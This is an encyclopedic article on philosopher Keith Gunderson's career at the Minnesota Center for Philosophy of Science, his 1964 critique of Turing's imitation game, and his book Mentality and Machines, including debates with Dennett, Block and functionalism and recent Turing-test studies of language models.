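# Keith Gunderson: career and work on minds and machines

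## Education, university posts and the Minnesota Center

Keith Gunderson was an American philosopher of mind who taught at the University of Minnesota and belonged to the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science. Philosophers remember him for his 1964 criticism of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner who sees only typed answers must tell a machine from a person. They also remember him for *Mentality and Machines* (1971, second edition 1985), a book about which aspects of mind a computer program can reproduce.

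The fullest account of Gunderson's education is his obituary in the Star Tribune, the Minneapolis daily. A Minnesotan, he attended Macalester College in Saint Paul, went to Oxford on a Fulbright scholarship in the mid-1950s, and later earned a doctorate at Princeton. Neither the obituary nor the University of Minnesota Press's short author notes for his books include the year of the doctorate or the title of the dissertation. His publications start in 1964. Philosophie.ch's *Keith Gunderson*, a bibliography on a Swiss philosophy site, lists two items for that year: the Turing paper, published in the journal *Mind*, and a comment on an essay by the philosopher Virgil Aldrich about whether there are criteria for "encountering God".

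### From UCLA to Minnesota

The Star Tribune's account of Gunderson's career goes straight from Princeton to Minnesota. Evidence that he held a post in between comes from Herbert Feigl, the philosopher who founded the Minnesota Center and directed it until 1971. Feigl published a long essay on mind and brain in 1958 and reissued it with a postscript as the book *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967). In the preface to the postscript, signed in April 1967, he thanked colleagues for their criticism, "most recently and prominently" Professor Keith Gunderson and Dr. Judith Economos, "both at UCLA". Economos had finished a doctorate there early that year.

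A later recollection seems to put Gunderson in Minneapolis earlier. In the preface to *Physical Theory and its Interpretation* (Demopoulos and Pitowsky 2006), a collection of essays in honour of the philosopher of physics Jeffrey Bub, William Demopoulos recalls meeting Bub at Minnesota. Demopoulos was a graduate student there, and Bub was a postdoctoral fellow, first in chemistry and then at the Center. Demopoulos says that the Center flourished in the mid-1960s and lists its staff "at the time Jeff and I were there" as Feigl, Grover Maxwell, Paul Meehl, Roger Stuewer and Gunderson.

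Feigl is the more reliable source for the date of Gunderson's move to Minnesota. He was writing about the present, had reason to know where his most recent critic worked, and gave the month and year in his preface. Demopoulos was recalling, some forty years later, a stay whose length he does not give. The two accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Feigl's preface names Demopoulos among his graduate students, so Demopoulos was at Minnesota by the spring of 1967 and need only have stayed a little longer to see Gunderson arrive. Demopoulos remembers Gunderson on the staff alongside Feigl, who retired in 1971, so Gunderson probably moved between April 1967 and 1971, more likely early in that period. Gunderson may have visited the Center earlier, as many others did, but nobody records such a visit.

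No source gives the year Gunderson was appointed at UCLA or Minnesota, or the year of any promotion. Feigl calls him "Professor", but this doesn't establish his rank, because Americans use the title for assistant and full professors alike. Gunderson was established at Minnesota by the mid-1970s. According to the publisher's description, some of the papers in *Language, Mind, and Knowledge* (1975), which he edited for the Center, came from a conference on the philosophy of language that he directed there.

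### What the Center was

Feigl belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna from the 1920s and wanted philosophy to use logic and meet the standards of natural science. He was Austrian by birth and a Czechoslovak citizen after 1918, from a family of Jewish descent, and he did not expect a teaching career in Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, he applied to American universities with letters from Albert Einstein, Alfred North Whitehead and others. McMullin's timeline of the field's growth, *Philosophy of science breaks out*, dates his first American post, at Iowa, to 1931 and his professorship at Minnesota to 1940.

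The Center opened in the autumn of 1953 on a grant from the Hill Family Foundation. According to an archival guide in the catalogue SNAC, it was the first center for philosophy of science in the United States. The Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science's *History* says that it almost at once became the leading, "and perhaps only", such institution in the world. That is the Center's own verdict, but it is believable for the first few years, since McMullin dates the centers at Boston, Pittsburgh and Indiana to 1960.

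Members of the Center also held ordinary university jobs. In their preface to its first book, *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis* (1956), Feigl and Michael Scriven name a core staff of four, all from the Minnesota faculty: Feigl; Meehl, who chaired the psychology department; Wilfrid Sellars, who chaired philosophy; and Scriven, a philosopher with a research post at the Center. They mostly held discussions, most of which they taped, especially those with visitors. They also wrote hundreds of pages of unpublished memoranda that students and faculty could use. They arranged conferences, and the guests gave public lectures during their visits. Visitors in the first three years included Rudolf Carnap, Gilbert Ryle, B. F. Skinner, Peter Strawson and Hilary Putnam.

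The Center's discussions led to *Minnesota Studies in the Philosophy of Science*, a book series that its resident fellows have edited since 1956. Feigl and Scriven report that all the papers in the first volume, except one by Skinner, either grew out of Center discussions or changed because of them. The Center describes much the same method for the series as a whole, in which participants argue face to face at a workshop on a narrow topic and then revise their papers for print. Editing a volume, as Gunderson did with the seventh, could therefore mean running the workshop as well as collecting the manuscripts.

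The Minnesota Center was influential for its size. In 1959 the American Association for the Advancement of Science devoted a section of its annual meeting to a large conference in the philosophy of science. By McMullin's count, 12 of the 21 main papers in the resulting book came from people who had done some of their work at Minnesota. Demopoulos calls the Center a bastion of positivist and neo-positivist thought, and remembers it as open and collegial. He adds that it became clear only many years later how much Feigl's personality had held it together.

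### The problem at the middle of Feigl's work

The Center began with the philosophy of psychology, and Feigl himself kept returning to the mind-body problem, the question of how thoughts and sensations relate to the brain and the rest of the physical world. His essay introduces the problem with a doctor who asks whether a patient has a pain in the chest, feels gloomy, or can read the fine print. For the doctor's purposes, these are questions about observable facts, and each can be tested objectively. The patient, however, feels the pain and can report it without a test. Feigl called such felt qualities "raw feels" and asked how they are connected with behaviour and with events in the nervous system. He also asked how the words people use for raw feels are logically related to the words of a science of behaviour or of the brain.

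Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Many of the physicalists Feigl discussed, including Carnap, Ryle and Skinner, started from how people learn words. A child learns "pain" in public, from others who can see the scraped knee and hear the crying. Without that shared setting, they argued, the word has no scientific use, and all that remains is something nobody can describe. They concluded that a science of mind should keep to what several observers can check. Feigl accepted much of this but thought it left out the person who feels the pain. He wrote that introspection is often unreliable but does let people describe something, and that a theory limited to tests and behaviour has not explained how that something fits in. He suspected that many philosophical positions since the eighteenth century appealed to people because they wanted to avoid this problem.

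Feigl defended the identity theory, the view that mental states are brain states. On this view, a patient's chest pain is real, the patient is right to report it, and it is a state of the patient's brain. The theory is a claim about what exists, not about what words mean. Someone can understand the word "pain" and know nothing about neurons, just as people talked about lightning for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it is an electrical discharge. The theory is therefore a form of physicalism that does not require translating talk of pain into talk of wincing and groaning. However, the identity theorist has to explain how the patient can know the pain by having it while a doctor would know the same thing by examining the brain.

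In the preface to his 1958 essay, Feigl wrote that his colleagues Meehl, Sellars and Scriven each disagreed with him on several fundamental points, for different reasons. Meehl and Sellars had argued in the first volume of the series that raw feels of colour might be something genuinely new that appears when a physical system becomes complex enough, and that they might still have effects of their own without upsetting the usual scientific idea of a cause. By 1967 Feigl himself admitted to "second and third thoughts" about the identity theory, the view that mind and body are one thing. He still thought the view plausible if stated more carefully, but he called his own restatement only a "blueprint".

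Feigl was revising his main theory when he thanked Gunderson as one of the critics who had helped him most. Gunderson was then at another university and was known, if at all, for a paper about machines. The preface gives no details of his criticism. Gunderson's own treatment of the mind-body problem appeared in the Center's series in 1970, and a University of Hawaii Press collection on the subject reprinted it in 1975. Feigl (1972), in *Preface*, also thanked the Center for helping to fund a mind-body conference in Hawaii.

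### The Center after Feigl

When Feigl retired in 1971, his associate Grover Maxwell became director of the Center and ran it for the next ten years. According to the Center's history, it had only four philosophers of science as members in that decade, and losing even one mattered. Maxwell died in 1981. John Earman, who worked on the philosophy of space and time, began to think about leaving and moved to Pittsburgh four years later. The philosophy department hired Philip and Patricia Kitcher, Philip became director, and a large federal humanities grant paid for a two-year institute on consensus in the philosophy of science. The Kitchers left for San Diego in 1986. The university appointed Ronald Giere and Geoffrey Hellman in 1987 and made Giere director at once. Under Giere the membership grew, and the Center and the university's history of science program together won an $800,000 training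 grant from the National Science Foundation.

Gunderson does not appear in the Center's own short history, which mostly covers its directors, and he was never one of them. Other records show that he was associated with the Center through much of this period. The publisher's author note in *Mentality and Machines* (Gunderson 1985) calls him a professor of philosophy at Minnesota and a member of the Center, so he was still a member in the lean years between Maxwell's death and Giere's arrival. In 1989 he contributed an essay, "Leibniz's Walk-in Machine, Perception, and the Perils of Physicalism", to a memorial volume for Maxwell. Its title shows that he was still working on the questions that had occupied Feigl. Little can be said about his regular work at the Center beyond the conference, the edited volume and these papers. The early staff left tapes and memoranda as well as books, and much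 of an active member's contribution could have gone into those.

### Poetry, retirement and death

Gunderson was also a working poet. Minnesota Public Radio reported that he was one of five Minnesotans to win a $10,000 fellowship from the State Arts Board, and he discussed his poetry and philosophy with the interviewer, Fushan, in *Arts Grants*. He dated his first good poems to about 1961 or 1962 and said that for a long time they had nothing to do with his philosophy. The first link he noticed was that writing poems gave him examples for his lectures on aesthetics, the philosophy of art. His best-known poems, about a childhood in a south Minneapolis apartment building, are each a single long sentence. He later combined the two interests in the papers "Purposes and Poetry" (1979) and "Minds and Poems" (2009).

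The date of Gunderson's retirement is missing from the record. The 1985 author note still lists him as a professor. The note to a later reissue of his *Language, Mind, and Knowledge* describes him as professor emeritus and a former research associate of the Center, and the directory PhilPeople lists him among Minnesota's retired faculty without a year. The last item in the Philosophie.ch bibliography is "Minds and Poems". He died on October 14, aged 78, but the Star Tribune obituary does not include the year.

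## The 1964 criticism of Turing's imitation game

Gunderson's paper "The Imitation Game" takes its title from the game in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator (C) sits in a separate room from a man (A) and a woman (B), knows them only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the man and which is the woman. C asks them questions, such as how long X's hair is, and they type their answers so that C cannot identify them by voice. A tries to make C decide wrongly, while B tries to help C. Turing thought B's best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she was the real woman would not help, because the man could type the same thing.

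Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He asked whether C would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, and wrote that such questions "replace our original, 'Can machines think?'" According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the man's success rate is therefore the pass mark, so if he fools C three times in ten, the machine must too. Most later writers drop the contrast between man and woman and have C tell a machine from a person.

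Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because he thought the question too vague to discuss, and because typed conversation can cover almost any subject while hiding what the players look like. To critics who said that a machine must be conscious to think, he replied that nobody can inspect another person's consciousness either. People politely assume that everyone thinks, and he wanted them to extend the same courtesy to machines.

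The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the claim that a computer could win the game from the claim that winning is a good test of intelligence. People discussing Turing often conflate the two. Gunderson attacked the second claim, and his argument holds even if computers win every time.

### Rocks, vacuum cleaners and a steam drill

Gunderson's paper came out in April 1964 in *Mind*, the journal that had published Turing's. *Turing Test*, a survey of the first fifty years of debate (Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, 2000), describes it in some detail. Gunderson's paper opens with an absurd question, "Can rocks imitate?", and handles it exactly as Turing had handled "Can machines think?"

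In the toe-stepping game, C again sits in a room apart from a man (A) and a woman (B), and cannot see or hear them. C puts a foot through a small opening in the wall, and one of the players steps on C's toe. C has to work out from the way they step which player is the woman.

Gunderson then imagines a box of rocks fitted with an electric eye that works across the opening. Whenever C puts a foot through on A's side, the eye triggers the box and a rock drops on C's toe. The box now plays the part of A. Gunderson asks, in Turing's words, whether C will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play.

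If whether the rock box can fool the interrogator, C, in the toe-stepping game really replaces the question of whether rocks can imitate, then a box that fools C shows that they can. Gunderson thought this conclusion plainly false. He argued that the result would show only that a rock box can stand in for a person in the game. The rocks would not have imitated anybody, because "part of what things do is how they do it".

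Gunderson's next example is a salesman who advertises a vacuum cleaner, the Swish 600, as "all-purpose". He shows a customer how it sucks up bits of dust. The customer asks what else it can do, mentioning paper, straw and mud. The salesman is baffled, because he thinks sucking up dust is what vacuum cleaners do. Gunderson thought Turing was in the same position, because "thinking", like "all-purpose", covers many abilities and Turing could point to only one.

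The paper concludes with the example of John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. Gunderson wrote that the drill outlasted Henry at digging tunnels, and that this proved the work does not take muscles, not that the drill had them.

### The argument in premises

These examples support two separate arguments, and either could fail without the other. The rock box and the steam drill belong to an argument about how a result comes about:

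1. A win in the imitation game shows that the machine misled C as often as a man would.
2. Quite different capacities can produce the same result.
3. Whether something thinks depends partly on how it produces its results.
4. So a win does not show that the machine thinks.

The vacuum cleaner belongs to an argument about range:

5. Thinking covers many abilities.
6. Playing the imitation game is only one example of what thinking beings do.
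7. One example is not enough to establish a general ability.
8. So a win does not show that the machine thinks.

### The reply from open-ended conversation

Gunderson anticipated the obvious reply that conversation, unlike stepping on toes, is not a single ability. He suggested that everything a winning machine could do would still add up to a narrow range of abilities. In "On the Imitation Game" (1976), John G. Stevenson doubted that this answer was adequate, because the list of things such a machine could do would be impressive even if it left out some of human thinking. He accused Gunderson of ignoring what was specific to Turing's game.

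Stevenson's argument is stronger than Gunderson's here. In one of Turing's sample conversations, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then brings up Christmas. Each question depends on the last answer, and the interrogator can change the subject at any moment. That isn't possible with the rock box, which drops a rock whatever the interrogator has in mind. To use Gunderson's own example, the interrogator is like a customer who may empty a bag of straw, paper and mud on the floor and watch what happens. So premise 6, that the game is only one example of thinking, looks false or at least badly misleading.

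James Moor made a related reply in "An Analysis of the Turing Test" (1976). He treated winning the game as inductive evidence of thinking, not as its definition, and accepted that other evidence could later overturn the verdict. He argued that the game is a good source of such evidence because the test is severe and C can test, directly or indirectly, virtually every activity that people would count as a sign of thought. This weakens premise 7, because a long and varied sample of performance can be strong evidence of a general ability even though one narrow performance is weak evidence.

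The reply is much less effective against the argument about how results come about. Premise 1 only describes a win, so nobody needs to dispute it. Premise 2 is harder to believe of conversation than of toe-stepping, because it is much harder to rig a box to discuss sonnets than to drop a rock. But that difference in difficulty does not prove that conversation requires thought.

The two sides disagree mainly about premise 3. On the behaviourist reading of Turing, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, so the premise is false. Moor agreed that facts about a machine's insides might change a verdict that it thinks, but denied that anyone must have those facts before reaching the verdict. Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a machine's structure, program and surroundings could explain its success without mentioning thought. Moor answered that the two explanations need not conflict, since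 one can describe the same machine at the level of its circuits, its program or its mind.

Part of the parody's force also comes from the verb "imitate". To imitate someone is to try to be like them, and a rock does not try to do anything. Many other verbs do not require trying. The steam drill digs tunnels, even though it has no muscles. A defender of Turing can accept everything Gunderson wrote about John Henry and reply that thinking is like digging, so a computer can think without a brain just as the drill dug without muscles. Gunderson's argument works only if thinking is like having muscles, and the examples do not settle which comparison is right.

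Even so, Gunderson was right about the word "replace". If a win is evidence that a machine thinks, as Moor held, then "Can machines think?" is still the question, and the game is one way to investigate it. Turing may have wanted no more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he stated his own forecast as a probability. He predicted that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. On that reading, Gunderson refuted what Turing wrote about replacing the question, but not the more modest use of the game as a source of evidence.

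### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that counters the reply from conversation. Its builders have stored a suitable response to every possible input at every stage of an exchange, so the machine just looks up and prints the response to whatever C types. In the version that philosophers nicknamed "Blockhead", the stored responses cover everything that could happen to a creature in its lifetime. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the basic idea against Turing in 1956, eight years before Gunderson's paper.

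Saygin and colleagues connect Block's argument with Gunderson's remark that how things do something is part of what they do. Both men held that intelligence depends on process as well as behaviour. Block's example is stronger in one respect, because his machine can talk about sonnets, chess or anything else C thinks of. If such a machine is possible and does not think, no amount of good conversation strictly guarantees thought. The rock box could not show this, since it wins only at a game in which C learns almost nothing.

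Gunderson's example, unlike Block's, is something a person could build in an afternoon. Drew McDermott calculated in 2014 that a table for a conversation of only 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. A defender of Turing can therefore say that no real winner of the game will work like Block's machine. But a real winner still might not think, because there may be other ways to simulate thought that do fit in the universe. Some philosophers also deny that Block's machine is mindless, arguing that it processes information, though very inefficiently. Block cannot make Gunderson's complaint about range, because a table that covers a lifetime of conversation leaves nothing out.

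### Reprints, surveys and Descartes

Alan Ross Anderson reprinted Gunderson's *Mind* paper in the anthology *Minds and Machines* (1964), and Gunderson used it again in his 1971 book. Saygin and colleagues began their review of the philosophical debate of the 1960s and 1970s with Gunderson, and devoted a section to his examples of the rocks and the vacuum cleaner. They also cite him, along with Block, for the view that a machine's internal workings matter to whether it is intelligent.

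The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gunderson with being among the first to find Turing's idea foreshadowed in René Descartes. This was the subject of another 1964 paper, "Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, and Machines". In a passage from the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), quoted in Wikipedia's *Turing test* article, Descartes allowed that a machine could utter words, and could even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in the right place, but denied that it could arrange its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. He added that a machine might do some things as well as people do but would fail at others, because it could handle only the situations its parts were built for, whereas reason is useful in every kind of situation.

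Descartes and Turing therefore chose much the same test and expected opposite results. Descartes was sure that machines would fail, and took this as a sign that people have something machines lack. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician who argued in *Man a Machine* (1747) that people are themselves machines, thought the gap was smaller and believed that a well-taught ape might learn to speak. Descartes's second point is close to Gunderson's complaint about the vacuum cleaner, since both men held that doing one thing well is poor evidence of a general ability.

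In 1964 the only known link between Descartes and Turing was a similarity between their texts. In 2011, Darren Abramson published archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his paper.

### What happened when machines began to win

Machines can now win a version of the game. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36 percent without that persona. The figures for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were 56 and 38 percent. Judges picked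 ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent of its games. The researchers then ran 396 games of fifteen minutes, in which judges picked the newer GPT-5 59 percent of the time, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit and ran their games in Finnish, expecting ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Both teams compared the judges' accuracy with chance, whereas Turing had compared the machine's success with that of a man pretending to be a woman.

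None of these wins counts against Gunderson's argument about how results come about, because he assumes from the start that the rock box wins. Some of the scores even support his argument. GPT-4.5's score doubled when only its instructions changed. GPT-4o, which had no persona, scored 21 percent, slightly below ELIZA, although it can do vastly more. A program's score in these games is weak evidence of what it can do and even weaker evidence of how it does it.

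The results do bear on the argument about range. These programs kept up conversations that judges could take wherever they liked, for as long as 100 minutes in the Finnish games, which is hard to describe as a single trick. But the judges used little of this freedom. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Better evidence of range comes from outside the game. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen observes that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people, and concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

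## What programs can and cannot reproduce: Mentality and Machines

Gunderson's criticism of Turing's test left open which mental abilities a computer might really have. He took up that question in *Mentality and Machines*, where he divided the aspects of mind into two groups. A computer program can reproduce the program-receptive aspects, such as solving problems. He thought programming alone does not reproduce the program-resistant aspects, such as feeling pain, however good the programmer.

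In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), also a chapter of his collection *Brainstorms* (1981), the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett credited Gunderson with noticing a pattern in the record of artificial intelligence. The successes had come with "sapient" features of mind, which have to do with carrying out tasks, and the failures and false starts with "sentient" features, which have to do with feeling. By the late 1970s computers played superb checkers and good chess, found unexpected proofs of theorems, and held fairly sophisticated conversations in English on narrow subjects, but no program plausibly felt pain. Dennett nonetheless thought the distinction between sapient and sentient features explained too little.

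This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a programmer can tell from the board whether a machine plays chess, but no comparable check exists for pain. If a program had felt pain in 1970, it is hard to see how anyone would have found out. Gunderson therefore needed a reason to expect the pattern to continue, and comparing two cases shows what that reason might be.

### Proving a theorem and feeling a pain

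A proof in formal logic is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One such rule lets you add *q* to a list that already contains *p* and "if *p* then *q*". A program can look for a proof by working backwards from the formula it has to prove, finding others that would yield it, until it reaches the axioms. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program of this kind, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Anyone can check such a proof line by line, and its validity does not depend on what produced it.

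Allowing programs this much is slightly at odds with Gunderson's 1964 remark that how a thing does something is part of what it does, since the Logic Theorist did not have to work as a mathematician would. But he can keep both claims if reproducing an ability means completing the task by a process that actually performs it. Searching for a proof meets that standard, unlike the response of a box that drops a rock on cue. Dennett draws a related line between artificial intelligence, where inhuman methods are acceptable, and the computer simulation of human thought, where the methods matter.

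Dennett imagined trying to satisfy a sceptic by repeatedly improving a program that simulates pain. In the first version, the user types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto somebody's unanaesthetised left foot, and the computer prints that the victim is jumping about on the right foot, screaming, with a tear in one eye. The programmers test it by varying the object, the height and the part of the body, and checking that the output changes plausibly. The sceptic complains that this covers only outward behaviour, so the programmers add nerve signals, a faster heartbeat, a distracted mind and a new memory. The sceptic replies that these are the causes and effects of pain, and that the pain itself is missing. The programmers then add a line stating that there is a pain in the left foot, and after that a description of how it feels, from a dull pressure through throbbing to stabbing agony.

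The final version of the program might describe pain better than most patients can. A sceptic will still object that nothing like pain is happening inside the computer, and Dennett agreed. He compared the program to a meteorologist's simulation of a hurricane, which uses descriptions of the weather to produce descriptions of what the storm will do next. The simulation can be good without getting anyone wet or changing the air pressure inside the computer. It works out what a theory of hurricanes predicts, and the pain program does the same for a theory of pain.

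A program that goes through the steps of proving a theorem proves it, while a program that goes through the steps of a pain only produces a description of one. This difference makes sense of Gunderson's two groups, but it gives no special support to the idea that pain is mysterious. Programs also produce only descriptions of hurricanes, digestion and rust, none of which is mental. Pain, like these, is something that happens, whereas proving a theorem is a task, which is done once the right result has come about in the right way.

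Some everyday words, such as "pain", also cover both program-receptive and program-resistant features. A person whose foot is injured by an anvil guards the foot, avoids anvils afterwards and can tell a doctor where it hurts. An engineer could program a robot with sensors and limbs to do all of this, so these parts of being in pain are program-receptive. The hurting itself, which Feigl would have called a raw feel, is program-resistant.

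### The papers that led to the book

Gunderson wrote about robots before he wrote about Turing. His "Interview with a Robot" appeared in the journal *Analysis* in June 1963, a year before the earliest entry in the Philosophie.ch bibliography. Philosophers had been arguing about robots in *Analysis* since 1959, when Paul Ziff claimed there that a robot could not have feelings. Ziff argued partly that a robot acts as it was programmed to act, so its groans are evidence about the programmer and not about the robot. In 1964 Hilary Putnam, an early visitor to the Minnesota Center, held instead that whether to count a robot as conscious was ultimately for people to decide, and not something they could discover.

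Gunderson's 1968 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, "Robots, Consciousness, and Programmed Behaviour", is part of the same dispute. Ziff was right that a groan is poor evidence of pain when an engineer has programmed the machine to groan. But being programmed does not by itself rule out feeling, since genes and upbringing also shape how people react to injury, and people still feel pain. Gunderson built his distinction around the more useful question of what a program can and cannot give a machine.

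Gunderson approached the same questions through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave a talk, *Cybernetics and mind-body problems*, at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in New York in December 1965. It was due to appear in *Methodos*, but the journal closed, and *Inquiry* published it in 1969. He also wrote the entry on cybernetics for the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1967).

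In the notes to that paper Gunderson cites Hans Driesch and William McDougall, who had argued early in the century that mechanism could not account for the purposeful behaviour of living things. He also cites people who had built or programmed adaptive machines, including Claude Shannon, whose machine learned its way through a maze, and Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program improved with practice. These machines are a good answer to Driesch and McDougall, since they adjust what they do to reach a goal and work by mechanism alone. They do not help explain why an injury hurts. The title may have "problems" in the plural because a machine can settle one question about mind and body without settling another.

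The last and longest of these papers, Gunderson's *Philosophy and computer simulation* (1970), appeared in a collection on Gilbert Ryle. Ryle had argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to call people intelligent is mostly to talk about what they can do and tend to do, not about hidden events behind their behaviour. That account suits chess and proofs much better than pain. Gunderson compared the problem of saying what is mental to the tar-baby of American folklore, a doll made of tar that traps Br'er Rabbit when he punches it. He wrote that philosophers already had many fists stuck in it, and that the point of thinking about machines was just the hope that "Br'er Robot" would put up a better fight. He had the modest aim of using robots to better understand an old problem, and he did not need to believe that anyone would soon build an interesting one.

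### The two editions

Anchor Books published *Mentality and Machines* in 1971 as a 173-page paperback. The University of Minnesota Press published a second edition of 260 pages in 1985. Gunderson kept all the original essays and added a preface and a long postscript, in which he returned to his main themes and related them to recent work by other philosophers and computer scientists. By then the publisher was describing the distinction between program-receptive and program-resistant aspects of mind as "controversial".

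Both philosophers and people in computing noticed Gunderson's book. J. L. Cohen wrote a three-page review of the first edition for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1972. Kuch (1973) reviewed the book in *Computers and Society*, a bulletin for computing professionals, and Yaron Shavit reviewed the second edition in 1990.

### Did Gunderson think a machine could feel?

According to Dennett, Gunderson claimed in *Mentality and Machines* that getting a machine to feel is a very different job from getting it to think, and that it would take new kinds of hardware, if anything, rather than cleverer programming. Some readers had hoped the book gave them a fall-back position, on which machines may be able to think but cannot feel. Dennett thought they had missed the point. His account contradicts the Star Tribune's obituary, which credits Gunderson with the view that no machine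 could ever be conscious.

Dennett is the better source, because he was writing about the book's argument in detail and knew Gunderson as a critic. At a symposium in December 1972, Gunderson and the computer scientist Michael Arbib gave papers on Dennett's first book, and Dennett replied to them. Dennett also mentions that Gunderson was sympathetic to physicalism. If everything is physical, then a brain is a physical thing that feels, and it would take a further argument to show that nobody could build another. The title of Gunderson's later paper *Consciousness and intentionality* (1990) also refers to robots "with and without the right stuff", which suggests that he did not rule out a robot having it.

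The obituary therefore overstates Gunderson's view. He held that programming alone would not make a machine conscious, but he left open whether a machine could be conscious for some other reason. The "if" in Dennett's summary matters because Gunderson did not claim that better hardware would work either.

### The functionalist objection

The most serious challenge to the distinction comes from functionalism, the view that something is a pain or a belief because of its function, not what it is made of. Dennett explains the idea with clocks. A grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show ten in the morning. They share a function, but they have no physical feature in common that everything else lacks. Similarly, two creatures with very different brains might share a belief or a pain. According to Turing machine functionalism, they share it when they are, roughly, running the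 same program and are at the same point in it.

If that is true of pain, then nothing about pain is program-resistant. The argument runs as follows:

1. What makes a state a pain is its role, meaning what brings it about and what it does to the creature's other states and behaviour.
2. Things made of quite different materials can have states with the same role.
3. The right program, running on a machine with suitable sensors and limbs, would give the machine a state with that role.
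4. So the right program would be enough for the machine to feel pain.

The first premise is very plausible for many mental abilities. In his reply to Arbib and Gunderson, Dennett imagined two teams that each build a machine to recognise faces. One machine might be electronic and the other hydraulic. One might compare lists of stored labels such as "balding" and "snub-nosed", while the other matches each face against stored stencils. If both can pick out faces they have encountered before and use this knowledge, then both actually recognise faces, despite their different materials and methods.

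Gunderson has to reject the first premise for pain, and the anvil program shows why someone might. The sceptic in that example had been given every cause and effect of pain and still thought the pain was missing. A functionalist will fairly answer that the program only described the role, whereas a robot would actually have a state that fills it. This answer makes the hurricane comparison much less useful to Gunderson. His case then rests on the intuition that a robot could have a state with exactly the right causes and effects and feel nothing.

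Ned Block gave that intuition its best-known form in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), which appeared in the Minnesota Center's series. He imagined China's roughly one billion people connected by radio to one another and to an artificial body. Each person follows a few simple rules, and together they carry out the program of a human mind for an hour. If the body stubs its toe, the system goes through the same steps as a person in pain. Block strongly doubted that the system would feel anything. Some functionalists reply that it would, and that the idea seems absurd only because nobody can picture such a large system all at once.

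In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument on the other side that is at least as strong. He asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same work. The person would behave the same way throughout and would still say that a burnt finger hurts badly. If chips cannot support feeling, the pain must either vanish at a single replacement or fade slowly while the person sincerely insists that it is as bad as ever. Chalmers found both outcomes hard to believe and concluded that feeling depends on how the parts are organised. A defender of Gunderson could accept one of these outcomes anyway, or could reply that a brain full of chips wired together like neurons is new hardware, not an ordinary computer with a new program.

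That second reply raises a difficulty about what counts as hardware. An engineer can usually build a program's steps directly into a circuit, and can write a program that does what a given circuit does. If Gunderson only wanted circuits with a different logical design, a programmer could copy the design on an ordinary machine, and the hardware would make no difference. So the hardware he had in mind must matter because of its physical properties, such as its chemistry or its electrical fields. Until someone says which properties these are, and why feeling should depend on them when recognising a face does not, "new hardware" is only a name for whatever is missing.

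Dennett was not a Turing machine functionalist himself. He saw no more reason to think two people who share a belief have the same program than to think their brains have the same chemistry. That is a good objection to the theory, but it does not answer the functionalist's argument against Gunderson. That argument requires only that one program would be enough for pain, even if people in pain differ from one another in every other way.

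Dennett instead traced the pain problem to contradictions in people's ordinary beliefs about pain. People believe, for example, that a pain is necessarily awful to the person who has it, yet some patients on morphine report that they still have the pain but no longer mind it. Because the beliefs conflict, he argued, no robot could satisfy all of them. He expected a good scientific theory of pain to change what people found obvious about it, and thought that engineers could then, in principle, build a robot to fit the theory.

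Dennett and Gunderson had already disagreed along similar lines in 1972. Dennett accepted physicalism but declined to match each belief with a particular state of the brain, and Gunderson found this neutrality dubious. Dennett replied that anyone who believes that 100 is less than 101 also believes that it is less than 102, and so on endlessly. Looking for a separate brain state for each of these beliefs would be like looking for a trail of molecules along every line of longitude. The reply works well for beliefs but is much less convincing for a toothache that starts at noon and stops at ten past, which looks like an event and must be happening somewhere. Dennett's main example in that reply was the face-recognising machines, and he noted that he was ascribing only a very restricted set of mental features to them. Gunderson's distinction is most useful here, as a reason not to assume that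 an account that works for recognition and belief will also work for pain.

### The dispute in 2026

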